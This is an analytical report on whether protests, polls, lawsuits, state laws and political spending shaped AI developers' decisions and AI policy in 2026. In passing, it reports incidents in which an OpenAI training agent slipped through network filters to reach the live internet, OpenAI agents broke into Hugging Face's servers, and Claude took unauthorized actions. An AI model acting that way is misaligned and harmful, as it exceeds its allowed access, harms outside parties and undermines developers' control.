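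| Pause some training for two weeks, announced August 18 | The break-in, and signs that a new model was dangerously good at hacking | The same march, over five weeks earlier |
| Pause training and evaluation of its most capable models, September 20 to October 1 | An agent in training reached the live internet | PauseAI's surge of sign-ups in Britain that month |
| Shelve the GPT-6.1 Astra model, reported September 28 | The model fell short in alignment tests | The same surge |

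In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed the August pause to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The post does not mention protesters, boycotts or public opinion.

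The September pause happened because an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot service. OpenAI stopped that training run, then decided to pause its other work on its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and done more security testing, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) reports that the company's safety chief cited the shelved model's results in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

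OpenAI's silence about campaigners is weak evidence that they had no influence. Crediting protesters would invite more protests, and admitting a fear of lawsuits would help the people suing the company. OpenAI's actions are more informative than its explanations. The September pause began with the breach and ended after only 11 days, when public concern was as high as ever. If OpenAI had been trying to satisfy the public, it would have had little reason to resume then.

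The July marchers visited both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if the march had caused the pauses, both companies might have responded at about the same time. But when OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that by September 1 Anthropic had also paused some work, after cyber incidents of its own, and had resumed most of it. Two companies are a tiny sample, but each paused after its own accidents, which fits accidents as the cause much better than the march.

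Other pressures probably mattered too, and pressure from staff is the most plausible. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a July statement asking for the means to slow AI down, and said in September that he hoped the industry would slow. He has far more say over a training run than anyone outside the company.

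Regulation may have played a smaller part. Lehane wrote that OpenAI's safety rules require it to slow or stop when it cannot make a system safe enough. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish and follow such rules, so breaking them could have legal consequences. If campaigners helped pass that law, they may have had some influence on the pauses even if no one at OpenAI was thinking about the campaigners.

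Liability is harder to assess. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, but many of their claims resembled ones that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. California's suit, filed in November, is more relevant. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI missed signs of trouble for weeks. All nine state suits came after the pauses, but a company whose software has just broken into another company's servers can expect to be sued.

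OpenAI's own writing contains one hint of public pressure. Lehane argued that a technical lead will matter little if people do not trust AI enough to adopt it. But he gave this as a reason for safety rules in general. He cited a recent jump in capabilities to explain why OpenAI now supported some state bills it had not endorsed before.

Campaigners may have influenced how OpenAI responded to its accidents. The company had to fix its security, but it did not have to announce a pause or describe it in such detail. Three years of arguments about pausing may have made that announcement easier to make. Earlier protests helped shape Germany's response to Fukushima in a similar way, but historians can point to a law and a political party that the German movement had produced, and nobody has yet found anything comparable inside OpenAI.

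### Anthropic and the option to slow down

Anthropic has said that having the option to slow or pause AI development would be good for the world. In July 2026 it endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". OpenAI's official account also supported the statement, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

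Huxiu treats the Hugging Face break-in, about a week earlier, as the trigger. That may explain why so many people signed so quickly, but the statement does not mention the break-in. Its stated worry is that companies may soon automate AI research and lose the ability to understand or control the results. Amodei did not need protesters to alert him to such risks, since he had said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI going "really, really badly".

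One man's hunger strike in London may have contributed slightly to the statement, though the evidence is weak. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed it, noted that prominent leaders including Hassabis had already supported the ability to slow down. Hassabis's remark may have made it easier for employees to sign, but it is doubtful that the hunger strike prompted the remark.

The 2026 statement asked a government to help build a way to stop, whereas the 2023 letter had asked the companies themselves to stop. A company could therefore endorse the 2026 statement and continue training. Axios called "pacing" the "more anodyne term" and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

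### Why a conditional promise is cheap

Trazzi demands that each company pause if the others do. The demand is appealing because it addresses the companies' main excuse, that a developer who stops alone will fall behind. A company also gives up very little by accepting the demand.

If a company promises to pause only if its rivals do too, the promise has a lower expected cost when the rivals are less likely to join. Suppose a pause would cost the company $20 billion, and five rivals would have to join before the promise took effect. If each rival independently has a one in two chance of joining, all five will join one time in 32, and the promise has an expected cost of $625 million. If each has a one in five chance, all five will join one time in 3,125, and the expected cost falls to $6.4 million. That is less than OpenAI would lose if 30,000 subscribers canceled for a year.

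Acting on the promise is much harder. If each company waits for the others to stop first, none will, so they would have to agree on a date to stop together, on which companies count as "everyone" and on what counts as a pause. OpenAI's August pause, for example, stopped some reinforcement learning while smaller training runs continued. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may also break antitrust law. A company that could gain a decisive lead by training while its rivals paused would be tempted to cheat, so each would want to inspect the others.

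Campaigners could ask a company for steps it can take alone, such as naming the rivals whose agreement would be enough, stating exactly what it would stop, and letting outside inspectors practice checking. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, made a similar suggestion when he signed the July statement, writing that labs should start designing these mechanisms before the government gets involved. OpenAI has since proposed shared limits that developers could pass only by showing that their safeguards work, but it left the first threshold undefined, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. Pi and colleagues advise campaigners to treat putting a promise into practice as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. An obvious use of that pressure would be to get the first threshold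 defined.

### What would show influence?

Internal records would be the best evidence of whether public pressure changes what developers do. If OpenAI's leaders compared a two-week pause with a quiet repair in August and chose the pause partly because of what the public would think, someone probably wrote it down. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over such records, so the nonprofits' case could provide evidence of whether public pressure works even if it doesn't stop any training runs.

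The timing of a company's decision can help show that a campaign influenced it, but only when campaign events are rare. If campaigners hold ten evenly spaced events a year, and any decision in the 30 days after an event counts as a response, those periods cover 300 days. About four in five decisions made at random times would then count as responses. Timing would be much stronger evidence if a decision followed a protest and no recent accident, lawsuit or new model could also explain it.

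Comparing companies can't easily show whether marches work, either. The San Francisco marchers visited OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind but not Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July statement and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer signed it, whereas Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published his opposition the same day. This pattern could mean that marches work, or that campaigners chose companies whose leaders already talked about the danger. Meta's chief scientist also signed the statement, however, and the London marchers had stopped at Meta's office in February without any visible effect on Zuckerberg.

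Campaigners could get around this by choosing their targets at random. They could pick two of the five largest American developers this way and ask only those two to publish the conditions under which they would pause. If exactly those two did so, the chance of a coincidence would be one in ten. If they made a new random draw for a different demand, and again only the chosen two complied, the chance that both results were coincidences would be one in a hundred.

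## Does public concern about AI turn into votes and laws?

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but few choose candidates based on the issue. In 2026, public concern decided dozens of local votes on data centers. It had less influence on the rules for frontier developers. Those rules came mostly from legislators and specialist groups, who had the support of public opinion but not of a mass movement.

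### Many want regulation, but few vote on it

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports a survey of 1,330 US adult citizens in February and March 2026. In the survey, 65 percent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, and 8 percent said "too much". Most Republicans said "too little", as did even 43 percent of people who expected AI to have a very positive impact.

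Many also want AI to slow down. In a January Fox News poll, 59 percent of voters said AI was moving too quickly and 6 percent said too slowly, according to FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*. In May, nearly eight in ten registered voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation, according to Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2026).

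Few voters choose AI when they have to rank it against other issues. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters to pick the country's biggest issue from a list of 16. Only 2 percent picked AI, and 4 percent put it first or second, compared with 45 percent for the cost of living. In May, 1 percent of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts thought AI should be Congress's top priority, according to Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026).

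Pollsters get similar results when they don't give people a list of issues to choose from. For *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked 2,779 registered voters which one issue they most wanted their local candidates for Congress to talk about. Economic issues came first with 29 percent, and AI did not reach the 4 percent needed to appear in the published results. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, about 1 percent of Americans named computers or technology in the fall of 2026.

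These results are compatible because people can call any number of problems urgent but have only one vote. But the rankings probably understate AI's influence. A voter who blames a data center for her electricity bill may choose "cost of living", and one who expects AI to take his job may choose "jobs and the economy".

Voters who care about AI may also have trouble voting on it. Daniller and colleagues found that 51 percent of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, a far higher share than on any of the other 11 issues in the survey. A party could win some of these people over by taking a clear position, but until one does, they have little reason to change their vote over AI.

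A small group can still decide a close election. Suppose 300,000 people vote in a congressional district, and 2 percent of them, or 6,000, care about AI more than any other issue and want it regulated. If 2,000 of them switch from one major candidate to the other, the margin changes by 4,000 votes, or 1.3 percentage points. That is enough to worry a member of Congress in a close race, but most members hold safe seats.

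### The constituency PauseAI wants to build

In 2026, PauseAI's leaders used a hypothetical case to illustrate their theory of why politicians who accept the case for regulation still do nothing. An expert convinces a member of the European Parliament that AI could cause a catastrophe. To act on this, she would have to fight an industry that her government is courting for investment, and move before colleagues who are waiting to see who ends up looking foolish. Her constituents aren't writing to her about AI, so she goes back to the issues they do write about.

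PauseAI thinks a briefing that would otherwise fail could succeed if the politician had spent the previous six months hearing from voters who would remember the issue at the next election. As a real example, it cites Saskia Bricmont, who agreed with the group in Brussels but asked for more public support.

The table sets out PauseAI's five conditions for an international pause, three of which it expects a movement to supply.

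| Condition | Who PauseAI expects to supply it |
|---|---|
| A public mandate visible enough to make signing a treaty politically rewarding | The movement |
| Enough agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible choice | Mostly experts and policy groups |
| Enough political will in several major powers to make refusing unattractive | The movement |
| A technical and legal framework that is ready to use | Mostly experts and policy groups |
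| The ability to turn a sudden event into political action | The movement |

The third condition looks the hardest for PauseAI to meet. In mid-2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries but no organized presence in Asia, so it had few ways to build political will in China. PauseAI acknowledges that governments reached earlier international moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency. It argues that an AI moratorium needs such a constituency because companies and governments have much more to gain from continuing to develop AI.

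PauseAI is probably right that politicians see no constituency for AI safety. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff to name the three issues that would matter most to voters in November. Only 6 percent named AI or data centers, while 93 percent named inflation and the cost of living.

The weakest step in the theory is that letters and rallies will get politicians to cast votes that hurt them politically. There is some good evidence that contacting legislators works. *Call Your Legislator* (Bergan and Cole, 2015) describes an experiment in which constituents phoned randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. But no rich industry was fighting that bill, and legislators risked little by voting for it. They would risk much more by voting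 to halt AI training.

PauseAI's methods may also send a weak signal. Its online tool lets supporters email their representatives in under a minute, and it argues that the number of messages matters more to politicians than how they are written. In Lohmann's model of protest, however, people inform a leader by giving something up, and a one-minute email takes little effort. The numbers are small too. PauseAI's French branch estimated that one campaign had produced more than 1,000 emails, or about two for each of the 577 members of France's National Assembly if spread evenly. If supporters sent them all to 20 undecided members, each would get about 50, which an office is more likely to notice.

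Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, thinks organizing could even make public concern less persuasive. A politician who gets 5,000 messages cares less about those 5,000 votes than about the wider public mood the messages seem to reflect. If she learns that a well-funded group arranged them, she may conclude that the mood doesn't exist. Any group that supplies both the wording of the messages and the software to send them runs this risk. But unions and churches also organize their members' letters, and politicians still listen when they believe the members will vote accordingly.

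Bricmont's request doesn't show whether the theory works, because she already agreed with PauseAI. More public support might have made her more outspoken without changing how she voted. A better test would be whether a legislator who opposed a pause, or had a local AI industry to protect, changed sides after hearing from voters.

### How Congress kept state AI laws alive

The best evidence that public pressure can defeat the AI industry in Congress comes from the fight over federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most of these laws. Supporters said companies could not comply with 50 sets of rules. Because the ban was part of a budget bill, it could pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes.

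The opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians. Steve Bannon, the conservative strategist, campaigned against the ban on his show. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. In late June she agreed to a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws on children and artists, but she abandoned it a day later after opponents objected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

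That count exaggerates how many senators the opponents had won over. Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once the ban was clearly going to fail. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the ban, public pressure had to sway only four Republicans to defeat it.

Leicht credits populist opposition, expressed through Bannon and Blackburn, and says it worked because senators believed it was genuine. He writes that PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. Leicht opposes building an AI safety movement, so he has some reason to play down PauseAI's role, but PauseAI was so small in 2025 that he is probably right. The governors and attorneys general may have mattered more than either the populists or PauseAI, because they were defending their own powers and had direct access to senators.

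The industry's allies then looked for other ways to preempt state AI laws. Republican leaders in the House tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill late in 2025 and failed. On December 11 President Trump signed an executive order that let the attorney general sue states over their AI laws and told federal regulators to withhold broadband money from states that kept them, according to *The Nation Is Siding With Humanity* (vanden Heuvel and Nichols, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported signs of a voter backlash against AI in the off-year elections a month earlier. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a preemption law in a published framework.

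Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that the order served industry lobbyists against the wishes of most voters. It cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to have a role. Opinion is less clear on who should lead, with 52 percent in the Annenberg survey preferring the federal government to the states. Many voters might accept preemption if Congress passed strong national rules at the same time.

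An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and states continued to pass AI laws in 2026. By early December, California was enforcing its law on frontier developers, and New York and Illinois were due to start enforcing theirs in January. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so from January 2027 a federal law preempting state AI laws will need their support. Opponents of preemption have kept what they won in 2025, though the threat of lawsuits and lost funding could still discourage other states from passing AI laws.

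Defeating the ban on state AI rules was easier than passing a new law would have been. The ban's opponents disagreed about what the rules should contain, but they only had to agree that states should be free to write them.

### Did public pressure produce the state laws?

Three states have passed laws aimed specifically at frontier developers. The table summarizes the laws, based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

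| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus independent audits every year from 2028 |

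California took two attempts to pass a law regulating advanced AI. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed to. Polls showed majority support for AI regulation, but many technology companies and investors fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a panel of experts for advice. In 2025 Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the first bill, wrote SB 53, which focused on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it that September.

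Public opinion had not changed enough in a year to explain why the first bill failed and the second, SB 53, passed. SB 53 required much less of companies, so they had less to lose by accepting it, and so did a governor who wanted to keep the industry in his state. Advocacy groups such as Encode, a youth AI policy organization, lobbied for the bill, but nobody held mass marches for it.

New York's legislature also passed an AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Despite broad public support, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that weakened the bill and brought it closer to California's law. She signed it that December, days after Trump's order. Public support probably made it easier for her to defy the president.

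Illinois went further by requiring audits, so later laws are not always weaker. It could build on two laws that developers were already preparing to follow, which made each new requirement a smaller change. All three states had Democratic governors and legislatures. Most Republicans in the Annenberg survey also wanted more regulation, but no Republican-led state has passed a similar law, which suggests that public concern alone is not enough.

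Public opinion seems to have done more to allow legislators to act than to force them to. That can be enough for modest laws that specialists have already drafted, but a law that companies would fight hard, such as a pause in AI development, probably needs voters who will punish politicians for refusing to support it.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as Arnold & Porter explain in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

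The administration had spent the previous year fighting state AI rules, so the accord was a change of direction. Voters may have been part of the reason. The midterm elections were five weeks away, and in Puck's July poll 47 percent of likely voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, while 30 percent approved. But other events may also have influenced the administration. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and the company had paused its most advanced training nine days before the signing. More than a thousand employees of frontier developers had also asked the government to help control the pace of AI.

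The companies had their own reasons to sign. Illinois was going to require audits from 2028 anyway, and voluntary national standards give companies an argument against stricter state laws. The companies also gave up little by signing, because no court can enforce a voluntary commitment.

The White House announced deadlines in December, a month after its party lost the election, which suggests that the accord was more than a campaign gesture and that security concerns or the companies' interests also mattered. No published records show how much weight officials gave to each motive. Among the five stages of influence, the accord counts as a promise. The auditors will provide some enforcement only if they get real access and can publish what they find.

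### What happened in the midterms?

Voters had their clearest say on AI in local ballot measures about data centers, because these votes, unlike votes for candidates, concerned only that issue. The data center side lost 40 of 41 measures (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The measures were in ten states, and voters' concerns included electricity costs and local control (Betz, 2026, *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*). However, such measures usually reach the ballot where opponents are already organized, so the results don't show that other communities would vote the same way.

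Opposition to data centers had grown quickly. A Heatmap poll in September 2025 found the public evenly split, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported that opposition rose from 49 percent early in 2026 to 61 percent that summer. Household bills help explain why data centers became an issue for voters and superintelligence did not. In a poll that FiftyPlusOne describes, nearly a third of people who supported a local data center changed their minds if it would cost households $5 a month.

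Data centers and AI also came up in races for office. The table uses results from Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and Ruddock (2026), *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

| Race | How AI or data centers came up | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary in June | Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, was running | Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety |
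| US Senate, South Carolina | Annie Andrews, a Democrat, called her opponent "Data Center Darline" | Andrews |
| US Senate, Texas | James Talarico, a Democrat, wanted to end a tax break for data centers | Talarico |
| Governor, Texas | Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat, called for a moratorium on data centers | Hinojosa |

Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centers helped Democrats win. It may have helped in some close races, but Democrats did well across the country, including in races where AI hardly came up. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. In a July survey by Daniller and colleagues, 42 percent of registered voters said they thought of their vote as a vote against Trump. A Democrat who criticized data centers and won in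 Texas could easily have won for those reasons.

The winners' promises also differed from what safety campaigners want. Ending a tax break would make data centers more expensive to build in Texas without regulating the models that companies train in them. Even so, politicians have seen colleagues win while criticizing the AI industry, which may make them less afraid to vote for other AI regulation.

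### The industry's money

The AI industry has organized its own campaign to influence the same politicians. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, Stan reports, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are among its biggest donors. The network started with about $100 million, while PauseAI had raised less than $600,000 in about three years.

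According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC. The strategy is to raise a huge fund, support friendly candidates in both parties and punish a few critics. If it works, other politicians stay quiet and the industry never has to spend money against them. In Luders's terms, the money raises a politician's cost of regulating AI, while protest is meant to raise the cost of refusing to regulate it.

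Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million in the New York primary against Bores, the most prominent critic it tried to punish. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million to support him, and he finished second. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, or 42 percent of the two networks' spending on primaries.

Both sides could claim some success in this race. Bores, whom Leading the Future had targeted, lost, which may discourage other state legislators from writing AI bills. But his allies outspent his opponents, so the attack ads may not have been the reason he lost, and the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. The governor of Illinois signed his state's audit law a month later, but he is a billionaire who can pay for his own campaigns, so he had less to fear than most politicians.

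After the primaries, Leading the Future mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers told him that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican who lost to Andrews in South Carolina. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

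Success rates for this kind of spending can mislead because they count races that the backed candidate was already favored to win. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake's network claimed to have backed winners in about 92 percent of its races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side supported by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by November 4. Most of that money came from crypto, and much of it went to Republicans in a bad year for their party, so the losses don't prove that voters were punishing AI companies.

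Fairshake's loss to Sherrod Brown may matter more to politicians than the overall record. Fairshake took credit for defeating Brown, then a Democratic senator from Ohio, in 2024. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning to the Senate, and he won. White argues that the crypto super PACs get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of their dominance, and that this dominance has shrunk considerably. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million, though, and can try again in 2028, when the national mood may be different.

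The money on the other side did not come from a mass movement either. Public First has significant backing from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic has also given millions to a related nonprofit, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. Most of the Republicans whom Public First supported lost too. Public First helps politicians who favor audits and safety rules, but it probably would not support those who favor a pause that Anthropic's rivals had not joined, since Anthropic trains frontier models itself. Campaigners who want that kind of pause still have no comparable funding, so they depend more than anyone else involved on voters who care enough to change their vote.

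## Can groups with different grievances hold together?

People who oppose AI for different reasons have signed the same declaration and joined the same marches. They have had more trouble running an organization together, and nobody has yet tested whether they would turn down a concession that satisfied only some of them. The answer matters most to safety campaigners, because they are probably one of the smaller groups and want the largest concession.

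### What left and right agreed on

On March 4, 2026, a coalition of mostly American organizations published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which contains 33 principles. According to Hardin's *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (2026), the participants drafted the principles in workshops and ratified them in New Orleans.

Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck endorsed the declaration. So did Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. The organizations that signed include the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank; the American Federation of Teachers; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA; several Christian groups; and most of the better-known AI safety groups. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, signed, but the federation itself is not on the list.

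The table gives one of the more concrete demands under each of the declaration's five headings, and something the signers left open.

| Heading | A concrete demand | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | Prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support | Who would prohibit it, and how to include other countries |
| Avoiding concentration of power | No government bailouts for AI companies | How to share the profits from AI |
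| Protecting the human experience | Test chatbots before release for effects such as suicidal thoughts | Whether companies must check users' ages |
| Human agency and liberty | Let people delete their personal data from training sets | Whether artists can keep their work out |
| Responsibility of AI companies | Criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm | Which body would set safety standards |

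Some of these demands go well beyond any American law. But the declaration doesn't mention data centers, electricity, copyright, union contracts or an international treaty, which are the main issues for many of the campaigns that might join such an alliance. Leaving them out probably made it easier to get signatures. Residents and construction unions disagree about data centers, for example, and no construction union signed. The signers do include SAG-AFTRA, although the declaration doesn't mention contracts, and the North Carolina Environmental Justice Network, although it doesn't mention the environment.

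The signers also did not rank the 33 principles or promise to reject deals that left out other signers' demands. A teachers' union and a safety group can both endorse all 33 and still disagree about a bill that contains three of them.

Some of the leaders have continued to work together. A co-founder of the Future of Life Institute also co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organizations. The coalition's chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, had endorsed the declaration as head of another group.

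### Humans First lasted a month as a cross-party group

Humans First tried the harder task of bringing ordinary people on the left and right into a single organization. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, incubated it and lent it startup money. Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran, led the conservative wing. She had helped get the permit for the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol, though she did not take part in the attack. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had organized events for Kamala Harris, led the left wing.

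NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* describes a March 2026 meeting in a Manhattan church where about 75 people discussed worries ranging from human creativity to electricity prices. The group's main campaign gave MAGA supporters and progressives a common demand. It asked politicians to refuse money from AI companies and their investors, and its pledge named 11 companies, according to Spitfire News.

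Half an hour into the meeting, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, shared on X an essay that accused Humans First of being a fake grassroots movement. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* argued that effective altruists had built the group to sell AI regulation to conservatives. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and its donors have funded much of the work on AI safety. Joe Allen, a former writer for Bannon's show who helped found Humans First, denied that anyone had recruited him as a front.

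A month after the meeting, Humans First became a conservatives-only group led by Kremer. She said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the cross-party version had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right use different language and work in different ways. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* suggests that the accusations were also a significant reason for the change, because President Trump listened to some of the critics. (Transformer's main funder has also given millions to the Center for AI Safety.) Both explanations could be true. Allen left because he wanted the group to stay nonpartisan, and McCoy left while the left wing was becoming a separate organization.

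The change helped Humans First reach Trump's supporters. In May, more than 60 Trump allies signed the group's letter asking him to require government approval of the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). Whether the group gained influence over Trump himself is less clear. People familiar with the administration said Humans First had no access to the White House, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), and the accord Trump signed with AI companies in September was voluntary.

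Meanwhile, people on the left and right were still protesting together over local issues. That summer, more than 30 people joined a march that Humans First co-hosted against a planned data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Some progressives had emailed the local organizer, Renee Spaziani, to say Humans First's politics worried them. She said she had only just learned about Kremer's role in the January 6 rally, and that her focus was the data center. The marchers Transformer interviewed included Democrats, Republicans and people fed up with both parties. Few of them knew much about Humans First, but they did not need to trust a national organization to oppose the data center together.

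### Marching together in London

The London march of February 2026 brought together safety campaigners from PauseAI and supporters of Pull The Plug, which has closer ties to the climate movement. PauseAI later wrote that, at the assembly after the march, people who had come because of AI's current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord."

A marcher disputed this in a comment on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, da Rui and Fournes's essay for PauseAI. The marcher wrote that the organizing groups had agreed before the march to demand a pause. At the assembly, people discussed their concerns at tables of about eight. One person from each table then summarized them for the room, and somebody combined the summaries into a longer list. Extinction was on the list because some people had arrived already worried about it. The marcher did not think that anyone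 had changed their mind.

The same marcher favored joint protests but complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned extinction. This is one person's recollection, and PauseAI's core documents do describe AI as a possible existential threat. Still, a speaker facing a mixed crowd has an obvious reason to talk about concerns everyone there shares.

By November and December the two groups were marching separately. Neither seems to have announced a falling-out, and separate marches can suit groups that want different things from the same government.

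### When do coalitions form and last?

Sociologists have studied alliances between movements for decades, though mostly on the American left. *Social Movement Coalitions* (2017), a review of this research by Nella Van Dyke and Bryan Amos, lists threats, existing social ties, and compatible beliefs and identities among the conditions that help alliances.

Threats seem to be especially effective at starting coalitions. *Crossing Movement Boundaries* (Van Dyke, 2003), a study of student protests on American campuses from 1930 to 1990, found that local threats tended to unite groups within one movement, while threats to several constituencies at once brought different movements together. *Allies on the Road to Victory* (McCammon and Campbell, 2002) also found that political setbacks, along with similar beliefs, made American suffragists more likely to ally with the temperance movement, which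 wanted to restrict alcohol.

The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws fits this pattern. It put Bannon on the same side as Senator Elizabeth Warren, a progressive Democrat, according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*. But a coalition that depends on a threat may weaken when the threat recedes. Suzanne Staggenborg's *Coalition Work in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1986) found that abortion rights groups worked together readily in emergencies. Once the pressure eased, ideological differences and each group's need to raise money and keep its own members made cooperation harder.

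Existing ties help because people who have worked together already know whom to trust. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who now runs an AI safety group, recommended Kremer to Humans First. That tie connected safety advocates to conservatives, but it did not connect Kremer's supporters to McCoy's.

Party identity can lead people to leave a movement even when its cause hasn't changed. Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas surveyed people at American antiwar protests from 2007 to 2009 for *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011). Democrats largely stopped coming after Barack Obama won the presidency, although the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan continued. Kremer's conservatives face a milder version of the same problem whenever a campaign against AI companies becomes a campaign against Trump. Progressives may face it too if a Democratic president takes office in 2029 and courts the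 industry.

Groups also need a demand they can win together. Brian Obach argues in *Labor and the Environmental Movement* (2004) that unions and environmental groups cooperate more easily when each has a broad range of goals, because they are more likely to share one. Construction unions can be difficult partners for opponents of a project. In 2012 the Laborers' International Union left the BlueGreen Alliance, a coalition of unions and environmental groups, after other members supported Obama's rejection of the Keystone XL oil pipeline. A similar dispute over data centers could easily lead a construction union to leave a coalition on AI.

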